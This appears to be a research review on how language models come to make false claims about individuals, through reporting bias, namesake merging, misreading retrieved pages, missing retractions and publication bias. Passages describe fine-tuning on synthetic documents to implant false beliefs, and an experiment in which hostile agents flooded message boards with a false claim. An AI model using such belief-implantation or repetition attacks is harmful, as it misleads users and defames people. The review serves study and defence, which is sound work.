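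Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline to answer by default. Features that lead it to reply that it can't answer become active at the start of any conversation, and features for familiar names suppress them. Michael Batkin's name was unfamiliar, so the model, as an assistant, replied that it had no definitive record of a sports figure called that. The default can fail when a name is familiar but the model has little information about the person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The features for familiar names were only weakly active, but that was apparently enough to suppress the default.

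Two papers distinguish recognising a name from answering correctly about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found an internal signal in a Polish model that almost perfectly separated real names the model had learned about from real names it hadn't (0.97 to 1.00, where 0.5 would be guessing). But the model's statements about familiar names were not necessarily reliable. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found a signal that separated real names from invented ones in every model family tested, yet only one model, Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer without intervention. Adjusting the signal could raise its refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, or reduce its refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. The other models answered even when the signal marked a name as unfamiliar.

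This suggests that a court reporter is in a particularly bad position. Five hundred bylines could make the reporter's name familiar enough to suppress a refusal while providing almost no facts about the reporter's life. If the model then answers, most of what it has learned alongside the name is about crime. A model should usually refuse to answer questions about someone with almost no public record, like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, and can accuse him only if that safeguard fails. This combination of mechanisms is speculative, because the experiments used athletes, films and cities, and none counted accusations.

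### People who share a name

Tim Mitchell is a common name, so some of the 246 documents connecting it with London are probably about other men. Kang and Choi's counts can't distinguish between them, and a model has the same difficulty during training. If it treats two people with the same name as one, it will attribute each person's history to the other.

Reporting bias is much more dangerous to an individual when a model merges people who share a name. Suppose 20 people share a name, one of them has a conviction, and writers mention that person 200 times as often as each of the others. The convicted person then accounts for 200 of every 219 mentions of the name, or 91%. A model that treated all 219 as being about one person would conclude that this person has a conviction, and would be wrong about 19 of the 20. If 1,000 people shared the name and one had a conviction, the same skew would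 give that person 17% of the mentions. An uncommon name is less likely to have a convicted bearer, but if it does, most of what the model has read about the name will be about that person. The ordinary skew in reporting is then enough to push the probability that the model associates the name with a conviction well past one half, even without an unusual question.

The closest experiment found is about assistants that carry out tasks, not about biographies. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) gave them jobs such as sending an email when the user's contacts included more than one Alex. The assistants always chose the right tool, but sometimes sent the email to the wrong Alex. Every family of models tested made this kind of mistake.

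Older software has made the more serious version of the mistake. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, cite a case in which major credit agencies marked people's files as criminal because their names matched or resembled those of people under government sanctions. A language model has context beyond a name, such as a town or an occupation, which should help it tell people apart. But nobody appears to have measured how often models combine facts about two private people with the same name.

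### Mistakes made while reading a page

The errors described so far come from training, but a system that uses retrieval can make similar ones by misreading the pages it fetches, even if the model has stored no false belief. The errors in Google's summaries about James Keene may have come from misreading the Wikipedia page they cited. Copilot also searches the web, so its answers about Bernklau may have come from misreading his articles while it was answering.

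To read a court report correctly, a model must track which person goes with which action. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied how an open model, Qwen3-32B, does this with descriptions of eight characters in a row. While the model processed one character's description, its internal activity also contained the previous character's traits, in a separate form. The model used this second copy to work out who came after whom in the list, but used the original description to answer questions such as who is tall.

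This arrangement fails when a sentence requires the model to attach two people to one word. Bogdan and Lindsey's example is "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." When asked what Bob prepares, open models did little better than chance and GPT-4o also did poorly, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer such questions. The best models of late 2026 probably make few such errors, but a search engine that writes a summary for millions of queries may use a smaller and cheaper model.

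Current models make few reading errors in tidy conditions. When Hu and colleagues supplied the profiles of both scientists, error rates fell to zero in six of the eight set-ups and to 3.4% in the worst. Real documents are harder. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about 300 documents on American litigation and policy concerning TikTok. They found at least one unsupported statement in 30% of the answers. The rate was about 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which may have improved since. The models typically added their own interpretation or presented somebody's opinion as a general fact, and most of the errors did not involve invented people or numbers. In a crime story, the same kind of error would turn "prosecutors say he took the money" into "he took the money". If he didn't, that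 is a false attribution, even though the model has not confused anyone's role.

Models can also fail to notice that a word is a person's name. Pham and colleagues tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real but uncommon names that differ by one letter from the name of something else. In one of their examples, someone finds "traces of Adomite" at a work site and calls Adomite the culprit. Popular models took the surname for a substance, probably because it resembles the mineral adamite. Models found 20 to 40% fewer of these names than of common American first names. A model that makes this error would not accuse Adomite, but the error also means that software meant to remove personal details from a text may leave the least common names in.

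Researchers can switch retrieval off to separate the errors a model makes when reading pages from those it learned in training, but editing the pages is a stronger test. If a page describes Keene and Larry Hall, for example, a researcher could replace the name of Hall's prison with an invented one. If the model's summary then placed Keene in the invented prison, the model could only have got that name from the page.

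### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about who is at risk and which crimes the answers will contain.

| Explanation | Court reporter | Defence lawyer | Crime victim | Person with no public record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing, with no skew towards crime | Few errors | Few errors | Some errors, few of them crimes | Many errors, few of them crimes |
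| Guessing from over-reported events | Few errors | Few errors | Some false crimes and honours | Many false crimes and honours |
| Role confusion | Crimes from their articles | Their clients' crimes | The crime they suffered | No false crimes |
| Merged namesakes | A namesake's crime | A namesake's crime | A namesake's crime | A namesake's crime |

Bernklau's case fits role confusion better than general over-reporting of crime, which would not explain why the crimes in Copilot's answers matched his articles so closely. Keene's case also fits role confusion, but either explanation could account for the story about Holmen. These cases are weak evidence because the explanations came after them.

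The predictions about lawyers and victims are more useful because nobody chose them to fit a known case. A defence lawyer's name appears near as many crimes as a court reporter's, and a falsely accused lawyer would know how to complain. If co-occurrence alone were enough, there should be cases of chatbots accusing lawyers of their clients' crimes. None of the well-documented cases is of this kind, but there are too few of them for this to be strong evidence. Lawyers may also be at less risk because articles usually make their role clear, with phrases such as "his lawyer" or "defending". Articles also usually describe a victim as someone the accused attacked, whereas a byline is only a name. If these labels help, reporters should be at greater risk than lawyers or victims whose names appear near the same number of crimes. No published study seems to have compared the groups.

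An experiment could separate the effects of role confusion from those of over-reporting crime. Slocum and colleagues have shown that fine-tuning on generated documents can give a model a false belief. Researchers could use the same method with articles about invented people. One version of the articles would remove only the bylines. Another would keep the bylines on the court reports and add enough articles about people without convictions to bring the share of convicted people down to the true base rate. If role confusion is responsible, only removing the bylines should stop the model from accusing the reporters. The added articles should reduce accusations if over-reporting is responsible, mostly those against people who don't appear in the model's training data.

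## Why do acquittals, corrections and retractions fail to remove a false belief?

An acquittal comes after reports of the arrest, and a retraction comes after the paper it withdraws. The original text usually stays where it was. A language model could learn that the later text overrides the earlier one, but this can fail in three ways. The correction may be missing from the corpus, the corpus may contain many more copies of the claim than of the correction, or the model may train on the correction without learning from it.

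Most of the evidence comes from science and law, because journals and official bodies publish lists of their corrections. There is no comparable list of the news stories that an acquittal has made out of date.

### Corrections that are missing from the corpus

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched four public training datasets for texts that had later been corrected or withdrawn. One of them, peS2o, is a collection of scientific papers within a large open corpus. Gracia estimates that it contains about 12,200 of the 38,422 papers searched for, all of which journals had retracted before December 2022. For 115 of the 145 papers in a sample (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

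European law has a similar gap. When the European Union finds a mistake in a published act, it issues a separate correction and leaves the original publication unchanged. A legal dataset called EurlexResources contains the acts as first published, and Gracia found none of the corrections in the files checked. Of the 2,082 mistakes that could be tested, 1,989 (95.5%) remained in the text. Many were trivial, but in a random sample of 100, 46 affected the substance, such as a figure or the cases that a rule covers. For example, the French text of one directive gives the minimum time for keeping certain records as one year instead of two.

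These counts should be treated with some caution. Gracia set a pass mark in advance for checks on the method, typically 27 correct cases out of 30, and six checks failed. The search for retracted papers got 25 right, so Gracia measured its accuracy on 150 new cases, of which 145 were correct. The search of the legal dataset got 24 right and passed only after Gracia changed its rule. A single AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did the reading and classifying, and the only person who reviewed its work was a law student, who looked at a few examples. Gracia also has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool used in the study. The basic finding is still plausible, because a dataset of texts as first published will lack the corrections unless somebody adds them.

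A retracted finding may still be true. Among the retracted papers matched to peS2o, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% and plagiarism for 11%, and a plagiarised result may be correct. Similarly, an acquittal means that the prosecution did not prove its case, not that the defendant was proved innocent. In both cases, a model is wrong to present the original claim as though it still stood.

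### What models answer about corrected texts

To find out what models had learned, Gracia wrote 59 questions about serious mistakes in EU law, each with a different answer in the original and the corrected text. Five models answered without any documents to consult. Of their 295 answers, 57% matched neither version. Of those that matched one, 45% matched the uncorrected version. A model responded that it didn't know in only one answer.

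The 45% doesn't show that the models had learned the mistakes, because a model that knew neither text and guessed between the two answers would give the uncorrected one about half the time. Gracia also asked no questions about passages that had never needed correcting, so there is no ordinary error rate to compare the 45% with.

Gracia then showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. With no labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99 to 100% of the time, and the smallest 65%. The test was easy because the labels practically gave the answer, but it shows that most of the models could use a correction if something in the prompt marked it as one.

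Gracia also tested whether the uncorrected datasets caused the answers. If they did, a model trained further on a collection of legal texts that includes EurlexResources should give the uncorrected wording the higher score more often than the general model it was built from. Gracia predicted a difference of at least five percentage points. Instead, the legal model scored the uncorrected wording higher in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%. The study therefore shows that the corrections are missing from the data and that models often give uncorrected answers, but not that the missing corrections cause those answers.

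Famous retractions are a better test of whether models learn from corrections, because the training text probably contains reports about them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models, without web access, about 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual attention online. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B described 82% of the papers as not retracted, Google's Gemma 3 84%, and DeepSeek R1 88%.

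The models had learned something about retractions, since they identified 12 to 18% of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of the others. All three identified the same 14 papers, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. However, their explanations of the retractions were usually at least partly wrong. When they missed a retraction, they often answered that nothing in the title or abstract indicated one, so Thelwall suspects that they had not used what they had learned. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling them to answer from the title and abstract, and a different prompt might have brought out more.

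Users don't usually ask about retractions. In an earlier study, Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise disputed papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or a serious concern, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. The researchers also extracted 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. It answered yes, or nearly yes, two thirds of the time, according to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*.

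Tools designed for searching the scientific literature do no better. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools in the summer of 2025 on 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited. A tool succeeded on a paper only if it answered five questions correctly, from a general question about the topic to why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, succeeding on eight papers, while the three tools made for researchers succeeded on none. The test is small and strict, and newer versions may do better, but it suggests that publishing a retraction doesn't ensure that an AI tool will mention it.

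### Why corrections travel less far than claims

Newspapers seldom report how a case ended, partly because the reporter has moved on and partly because of what interests readers. Gordon and Van Durme explained reporting bias partly by one of Grice's maxims of conversation. *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*, by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, starts from another of the maxims, that speakers should be relevant. A new claim may interest anyone, but its retraction mostly interests people who have already heard the claim.

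In a simulation of 10 to 1,000 people, one person starts with a false belief, one knows that it has been withdrawn, and everyone else has heard nothing. Two people meet in each round. Anyone who has heard nothing adopts the false belief on meeting someone who holds it, and anyone who holds it gives it up on meeting someone who knows of the retraction. But people who know of the retraction don't mention it to those who have heard nothing. Nobody in the simulation is stubborn or biased, so anyone who still holds the false belief does so only because the retraction never reached them.

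If people share what they know indefinitely, the false belief always dies out, but in groups of 1,000 it first reaches an average of 90% of people. In a group of ten it peaks at about 40%, because the retraction can catch up sooner. If people share news only for a limited time, as they do in reality, the retraction can stop spreading while some people still hold the false belief, and those people then keep it permanently.

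The simulation also showed that delaying a retraction can make it more effective when people share news for a limited time. Hardly anyone is interested in an early retraction, so people may stop mentioning it before the false belief has spread, whereas nearly everyone finds a later one relevant. Retractions also worked better when they came from the person who had started the false belief, because they followed the same paths through the network as the belief.

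LaCroix and colleagues think the model also applies to many corrections in the news. But the model leaves out newspapers and search engines, which can reach a large part of the population at once, and it does not include doubt or partial belief. Its results are therefore hypotheses that need testing on real data.

In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) tested the prediction that a retraction spreads better when many people already know the claim. They compared 5,256 retracted papers with papers from the same journal, year and field that had the same number of citations up to the retraction. Over the next five years, the retracted papers with the most earlier citations lost the most citations, both in absolute numbers and, less clearly, as a share of what they would otherwise have received. Their retractions also attracted more attention online.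 Citations are an imperfect measure of belief, since researchers sometimes cite a paper to criticise it, but the results support the prediction. Retractions of obscure findings therefore seem the most likely to go unnoticed.

Even when a retraction reduces citations to a paper, the claim stays in circulation. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. They received 0.66 times as many in the first year after retraction and 0.47 times as many in the second. An earlier study that Mohasel Arjomandi cites found that only 5.4% of the passages citing retracted papers after their retraction mentioned it. So for every passage from which a model could learn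 of a retraction, about 17 others cited the paper without mentioning it.

### What a model does when it is outnumbered

Suppose that a corpus contains k statements of a claim and c statements that contradict it, in otherwise similar contexts. A perfectly fitted model would then produce the contradicting version with probability

c ÷ (c + k)

With 17 statements against one, this is about 6%. The formula leaves out anything else that might favour the truth, such as how well it fits with the rest of what the model has learned.

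*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested whether training favours the truth when true and false answers are equally common. The researchers trained small models on problems that each appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the models weakly favoured the right answers, perhaps because those followed a pattern and the errors didn't. In the main experiments, when the wrong answers followed a consistent rule, models of every size showed no preference. A false belief that someone committed fraud fits easily with everything else a model has learned, so training would presumably not favour the truth over it. This is an inference, because the experiments used rule-based problems rather than facts about individuals.

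Models are also sensitive to repetition in the text they read while answering. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents arranged a meeting through shared message boards, where hostile agents repeatedly posted the false claim that one participant was away all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the agents again whether the participant was travelling. When shown the full conversation, the agents gave the false answer 58% of the time. Removing the single most influential message lowered this only to 50%, because the other messages still supported the claim. Removing the repeated claims lowered it to 2%.

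A single outdated statement can also mislead a model. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gave models the latest version of a fact and varied what appeared beside it. Replacing an unrelated statement with an outdated version of the same fact made two models less accurate, and every answer that changed from right to wrong gave the outdated value. The outdated values often matched common knowledge, while the researchers had invented the updates, so the models may have been relying on what they had learned in training. Models have no such knowledge about most private individuals, so they might accept updates about them more easily.

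### Training on documents marked as false

Adding a correction to the corpus would not help if models learn the claim and ignore the correction. Slocum and colleagues provide the best evidence that this can happen. They repeated their experiments on giving a model false beliefs, but added a notice at the top of every generated document warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue.

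The notices lowered the model's belief in claims that contradict basic science or history, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible claims, such as invented recent events. A more conspicuous notice, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", made no difference to the plausible claims either. When Slocum and colleagues asked the model directly whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they weren't. It could evidently understand the notice, but training on the documents still made it believe the plausible claims.

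A different approach did prevent the false belief. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned the model on conversations in which an instruction listed the claims, labelled them false and told the model to pretend they were true. When questioned without the instruction, the model did not believe any of them. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role rather than what it asserts as itself. The same instruction gave only partial protection when placed above ordinary documents, which is discouraging because these make up most of a pretraining corpus.

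The apparent authority of a source also made little difference. Models believed the false claims about equally whether the documents mentioned well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Clear, consistent repetition mattered much more. If this also holds in pretraining, a court's announcement of an acquittal would influence a model no more than any other page. But earlier research suggested that models can learn to give more weight to sources that look reliable, so this isn't settled.

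A label's effect in training may also depend on settings unrelated to its wording. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) put each false fact in a tag at the start of a document and trained a model to predict the rest of the document, but not the tag. The aim was for the model to believe the fact only when the tag was present. This worked at the lowest of three learning rates, which set how strongly each step of training changes the model. At the two higher rates, the model believed the fact even without the tag.

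### From invented facts to real people

The generated documents in these experiments stated a falsehood outright, whereas most stories about a real defendant's arrest are accurate and attribute the accusation to the police. A model that learns from such stories that the defendant is guilty has inferred something they don't state.

The amount of text also differs. Slocum and colleagues usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to produce a false belief, and in their main experiments these documents made up half of the fine-tuning data. Fifty news articles in a corpus of trillions of tokens are a much weaker signal. But many of the false facts had to replace something the model had already learned, whereas most defendants are people it has learned nothing else about. Nobody knows how many articles it would take to give a model a belief about such a person.

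In the experiments, the notices were also in the same document as the false claim. An acquittal normally appears in a separate article from the arrest stories, so a model would have to learn that the articles concern the same person and charge. This seems harder than learning from a notice in the same document, but the experiments didn't test it.

Researchers could test this with articles about invented defendants, varying how many report each arrest and how many report the acquittal. They could mix the articles into a pretraining corpus and ask the trained model about the verdicts. In one version, they could add the acquittal to every arrest story, to test whether having both in the same article makes a difference.

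### Fifty articles about the arrest and one about the acquittal

If police arrest a woman for fraud, 50 articles might report the arrest and only one might report that a jury later acquitted her. That one article may not reach the corpus. If a company's collection process keeps each page with a probability of one half, independently of the others, the acquittal will be missing half the time. The chance that all 50 arrest stories will be missing is 0.5^50, or less than one in a quadrillion. In practice, pages may not be kept independently, and many of the 50 articles may be copies of a single news agency report. Since developers remove duplicates, the real ratio of arrest stories to acquittal stories in the corpus could be much smaller than 50 to 1.

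If the acquittal does reach the corpus, the arrest stories don't contradict it, because the police did arrest her. Only one article contains the verdict, and none disputes it. The formula for competing claims, which would give a 2% chance of the right answer, therefore doesn't apply when someone asks how the trial ended. But the model may not have retained a verdict that appears only once. Kang and Choi found that accuracy falls when a person and the right answer appear together in few documents.

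A model that hasn't retained a defendant's acquittal on fraud charges may still recognise her name and associate it with fraud. If it answers a question about the verdict anyway, it has to guess, and it will probably guess that the jury convicted her if newspapers report convictions more often than acquittals. Each part of this explanation has some support, but the whole is an inference that no one has tested on real defendants.

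A model is more likely to leave out the acquittal when asked a general question, such as who she is, because most of the text about her describes the arrest. This too is an inference from how pretraining works. An answer that mentioned the arrest but not the verdict would contain no false statement, but a reader could easily conclude that she was guilty, as readers of carefully worded crime stories tended to do in the study by Kreiss and colleagues.

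The article about the acquittal might strengthen the association, because it has to repeat the fraud charge. Slocum and colleagues' results give some reason to worry that a model would learn the accusation and not the denial. But an acquittal is an event, with a jury and a date, and a model may learn it more easily than a bare warning that a document is false. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

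Her chances are better if the system uses retrieval and finds the right page. If it fetched five of the 51 articles at random, it would find the acquittal about 10% of the time. Real search engines rank pages by relevance and often by date, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Once the system has found the article, its date and its mention of the earlier charge serve the same purpose as the labels in Gracia's test. The larger models nearly always used those labels correctly. Applying that result to news stories is another inference, because Gracia tested short legal passages and told the models that one version was a correction.

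## Do missing null results give models false beliefs about how people behave?

Psychologists once published many experiments suggesting that self-control runs out with use, an effect called ego depletion. In 2016 a large group of laboratories tested the effect again and found little support for it. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) uses this case to show how an AI system that found only the earlier papers could reach a false conclusion about people in general. This could happen even if each of those papers described its own data accurately.

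An experiment that finds no clear effect has a null result. Researchers and journals tend to publish null results less often than positive ones, which is called publication bias. This form of reporting bias could mislead a model about people in general, much as unreported acquittals could mislead it about a defendant. The model might believe that something affects people when it doesn't, or that it affects them more strongly than it does.

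### How many null results go missing

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several measurements of publication bias. Fanelli found that, among more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, the share reporting positive results exceeded 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed up a set of publicly funded American social science experiments and found that about two thirds of the null results were never written up. According to Chauhan, strong results in the same set were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up and 40 points more likely to be published.

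Registered reports give an idea of what the literature would look like without this filter. Before the researchers collect any data, a journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish the results, whatever they turn out to be. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found positive results in 96% of 152 standard psychology papers but in only 44% of 71 registered reports.

If 44% were the true share, the odds of a positive result would be about 0.8 to 1, compared with 24 to 1 in the standard papers, so the reporting ratio between positive and null results would be about 30. Researchers' failure to write up null results can't explain all of that. If they write up all of their positive results and a third of their null ones, the ratio is only 3. Journals may reject many of the null results that researchers do write up, and researchers may try several analyses until one gives a positive result.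 The true ratio could be well below 30, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would give null results more often however they were published.

### Why published effects are too large

A replication tests an earlier study's claim with new data. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, and only about 36% gave the same result. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, describes a larger project covering 164 papers from 54 journals, in fields from psychology to economics. About 49% of the papers replicated, 40% showed no clear effect and 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

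Publication bias can produce this kind of shrinkage without any misconduct. In an invented example, a course raises test scores by 2 points, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Many teams test the course, each comparing 50 people who took it with 50 who didn't. With groups this small, chance typically moves a team's estimate up or down by about 2 points. An estimate has to exceed about 3.9 points to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. About 17% of the teams get such a result, and their estimates average 5 points. If journals publish only those results, every published paper exaggerates the effect, and the average published estimate is two and a half times the true effect.

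If the course did nothing, about 1 team in 40 would still find a significant improvement, averaging 4.7 points. The individual papers would look much the same as before. To tell a useless course from a slightly useful one, a reader would need to know how many teams had tried it and found no significant improvement, but publication bias removes that information.

### Chauhan's null result gap

Chauhan defines the *null result gap* as a measure of how far the literature overstates its own success:

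gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true or replicate

For psychology, Chauhan assumes that papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful and subtracts the 36% replication rate, which gives 0.56. The corresponding estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

But the share of hypotheses that replicate isn't the share that are true. A replication can miss a real effect, and how often it does so depends on its power, the chance that it detects an effect that exists. If a share *t* of the hypotheses is true, and a false one passes by luck 2.5% of the time, then

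replication rate = *t* × power + (1 − *t*) × 0.025

If the replications have 90% power, a replication rate of 36% means that about 38% of the hypotheses are true, and the gap is 0.54. If they have 50% power, about 71% are true, and the gap is 0.21. The power of a real project is hard to know because researchers usually calculate it from the original effect, which is often exaggerated. Tyner and colleagues' replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects, but the effects they found were typically less than half as large.

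Replication rates can be low even without publication bias. *A large-scale in silico replication of ecological and evolutionary studies* (2024) estimated that studies with marginally significant results would replicate only 30 to 40% of the time in the absence of selective reporting. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to their replications and got rates from 29 to 75%. Chauhan describes the gaps as order-of-magnitude estimates, but they may be even less precise than that.

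Chauhan then argues that an AI system that does research would widen the gap, because it would retrieve too many positive papers, describe them too confidently and favour positive findings when judging its own work. Chauhan assigns each stage a multiplier and multiplies them (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) to get an "amplification index" of 2.18, but didn't measure these multipliers in any AI system. The 1.3, for example, is loosely based on a finding that AI summaries of scientific papers overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, which has no obvious conversion to a multiplier. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index could never show that a system had corrected the bias.

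The paper uses the same symbol for the growth factor, 2.18, and for the gap multiplied by that factor, 0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22. The second figure would be the enlarged gap, but a difference between two shares can't exceed 1, so it has no clear meaning. Chauhan interprets it as a sign that the system has "little remaining pressure to represent falsification", but the calculation doesn't show this.

More importantly, the gap describes the literature, not what models have learned from it. A model's corpus contains failed replications as well as the original studies, and the failure to replicate ego depletion is fairly well known. But no model can read null results that nobody wrote up. Lee hypothesizes that models overestimate how likely experiments are to succeed, and proposes a test. Researchers would give models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and compare the predicted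 chances of success with the outcomes. Lee reports no results. The test would need trials that finished after the models' training data ended, since otherwise a model might remember the outcome.

### How well models predict experiments

Studies that ask models to predict what people will do give more direct evidence. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers and calculated each predicted effect by comparing the simulated answers under different conditions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. They were also accurate for studies not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't just have been recalling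 published results.

However, a later version of the study, published in Nature, found that GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. A model that had learned effect sizes from a literature like the one Tyner and colleagues examined would exaggerate by about that much. The real effects in this archive were less exposed to publication bias than those in journals, because researchers had registered the studies in advance and the archive wasn't limited to published ones. The match is consistent with publication bias being the cause, but anything else that inflates predicted effects could also have doubled them.

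The high correlation and the exaggeration are compatible, because a model that doubled every effect would still correlate perfectly with the true effects. It would also predict every null result correctly, since twice zero is zero. So doubling alone doesn't show that a model believes in effects that don't exist.

Tests on published experiments reveal even less about null results. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the results of 276 field experiments from prominent economics research with 78% accuracy, though experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were harder to predict. Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the claims in the papers they sampled were statistically significant. On such a sample, a program that always predicted a significant effect would be right about 90% of the time with no information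 about people.

Lehr et al. (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data. This seems to conflict with GPT-4's success on studies it couldn't have read about. GPT-4 may have succeeded because new survey experiments often resemble older ones, so a model can guess well from familiar patterns. If so, a model would be most likely to make wrong predictions where those patterns come from a skewed literature.

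A model's predictions can also differ greatly from its own simulations. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), researchers had a language model play the people in several social scenarios, such as an auction. They then described the experiments to the model and asked how strongly each cause would affect the outcome. On average, it predicted effects 13.2 times as large as those in the simulations. Because the comparison is with simulated people, it doesn't show how far the predictions were from reality, but at least one of the two sets of effects must be far from what would happen with real people. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a simulation reveals what the model would predict if asked.

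### Studies that failed with real participants

A published study that later failed to replicate is the most relevant test of whether a model has absorbed publication bias. If the model has learned the published claim, its simulated participants should show the effect even though real ones don't.

*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) used 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project. Nine had replicated with human participants and five had not. The researchers generated 1,000 responses to each study from GPT-4o and three small open models. They repeated this at several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They then applied the same statistical tests as the human replication.

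The open models rarely reproduced the failed studies. At a temperature of 1.0, Llama and Qwen reproduced none of them and Mistral reproduced one. GPT-4o did much worse at the same temperature. Its scores imply that it showed the published effect in three of the four failed studies it could complete, but only two of the six successful ones. At the two lower temperatures it reproduced only one failed study.

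These results are mixed, and five failed studies are too few to settle the question. The open models' success is also less impressive than it looks, because when a model gave nearly the same answer every time, the researchers often couldn't calculate an effect and counted the study as one that hadn't replicated. A model that always chose the same answer would therefore be scored as correct on every failed study. At the lowest temperature, Llama reproduced none of the failed studies but only one of the eight successful ones, which suggests that it wasn't good at telling real effects from false ones.

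A failed replication doesn't prove that an effect is absent. Tyner and colleagues point out that the replication may differ from the original study in some way that initially seemed unimportant. If GPT-4o reproduces a result that failed to replicate with humans, it may have learned a published error, but in some cases the original study could have been right.

### Simulated people who are too alike

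Models could inflate effects even if scientists published every null result. Researchers often express an effect in a standardised form that allows them to compare studies:

standardised effect = difference between the groups' averages ÷ standard deviation of the answers

If simulated people vary less than real people, the bottom of this fraction is too small and the effect looks too large. Suppose two groups differ by 0.3 points on a rating scale. If real answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standardised effect is 0.2. If a model reproduces the 0.3 exactly but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the standardised effect is 1.0, five times too large.

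Saynova and colleagues found strong evidence of this problem. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 of the simulated effects exceeded 4.0 and one reached 21.6, whereas no effect in Many Labs 2 or the original studies exceeded 2.0. Raising the temperature, which makes the answers more varied, usually shrank the effects. A model is unlikely to have learned to produce an effect of 21.6 from journal papers, since no study of people had found anything like it.

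Low variation can also make a null result look like a discovery. With 500 simulated people in each group, a meaningless difference of 0.04 points, caused by some detail of the wording, is far from statistically significant if the standard deviation is 1.5, but significant if it is 0.3. GPT-4o's false positives may have arisen this way rather than from anything in its training data about the studies.

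The problem also appears in ordinary opinion surveys, which don't involve experimental effects. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that AI-generated respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. If every simulated member of a group gives that group's most common answer, a difference of 55% to 45% between two groups becomes 100% to 0%.

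Training models on real participants' answers can make their simulations more realistic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people in 210 experiments, and the models got better at predicting the results of studies they hadn't seen. This improvement doesn't show what made the original simulations less realistic, because individual answers reflect both how much people vary and how large the effects are.

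### Errors that neither explanation covers

Low variation makes standardised effects too large, but it doesn't by itself change the difference between two averages. Simulations can get that difference wrong too. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three small commercial models on an experiment that compared 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change among 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models received a profile of each participant and predicted the participant's beliefs, actions and support for climate policies.

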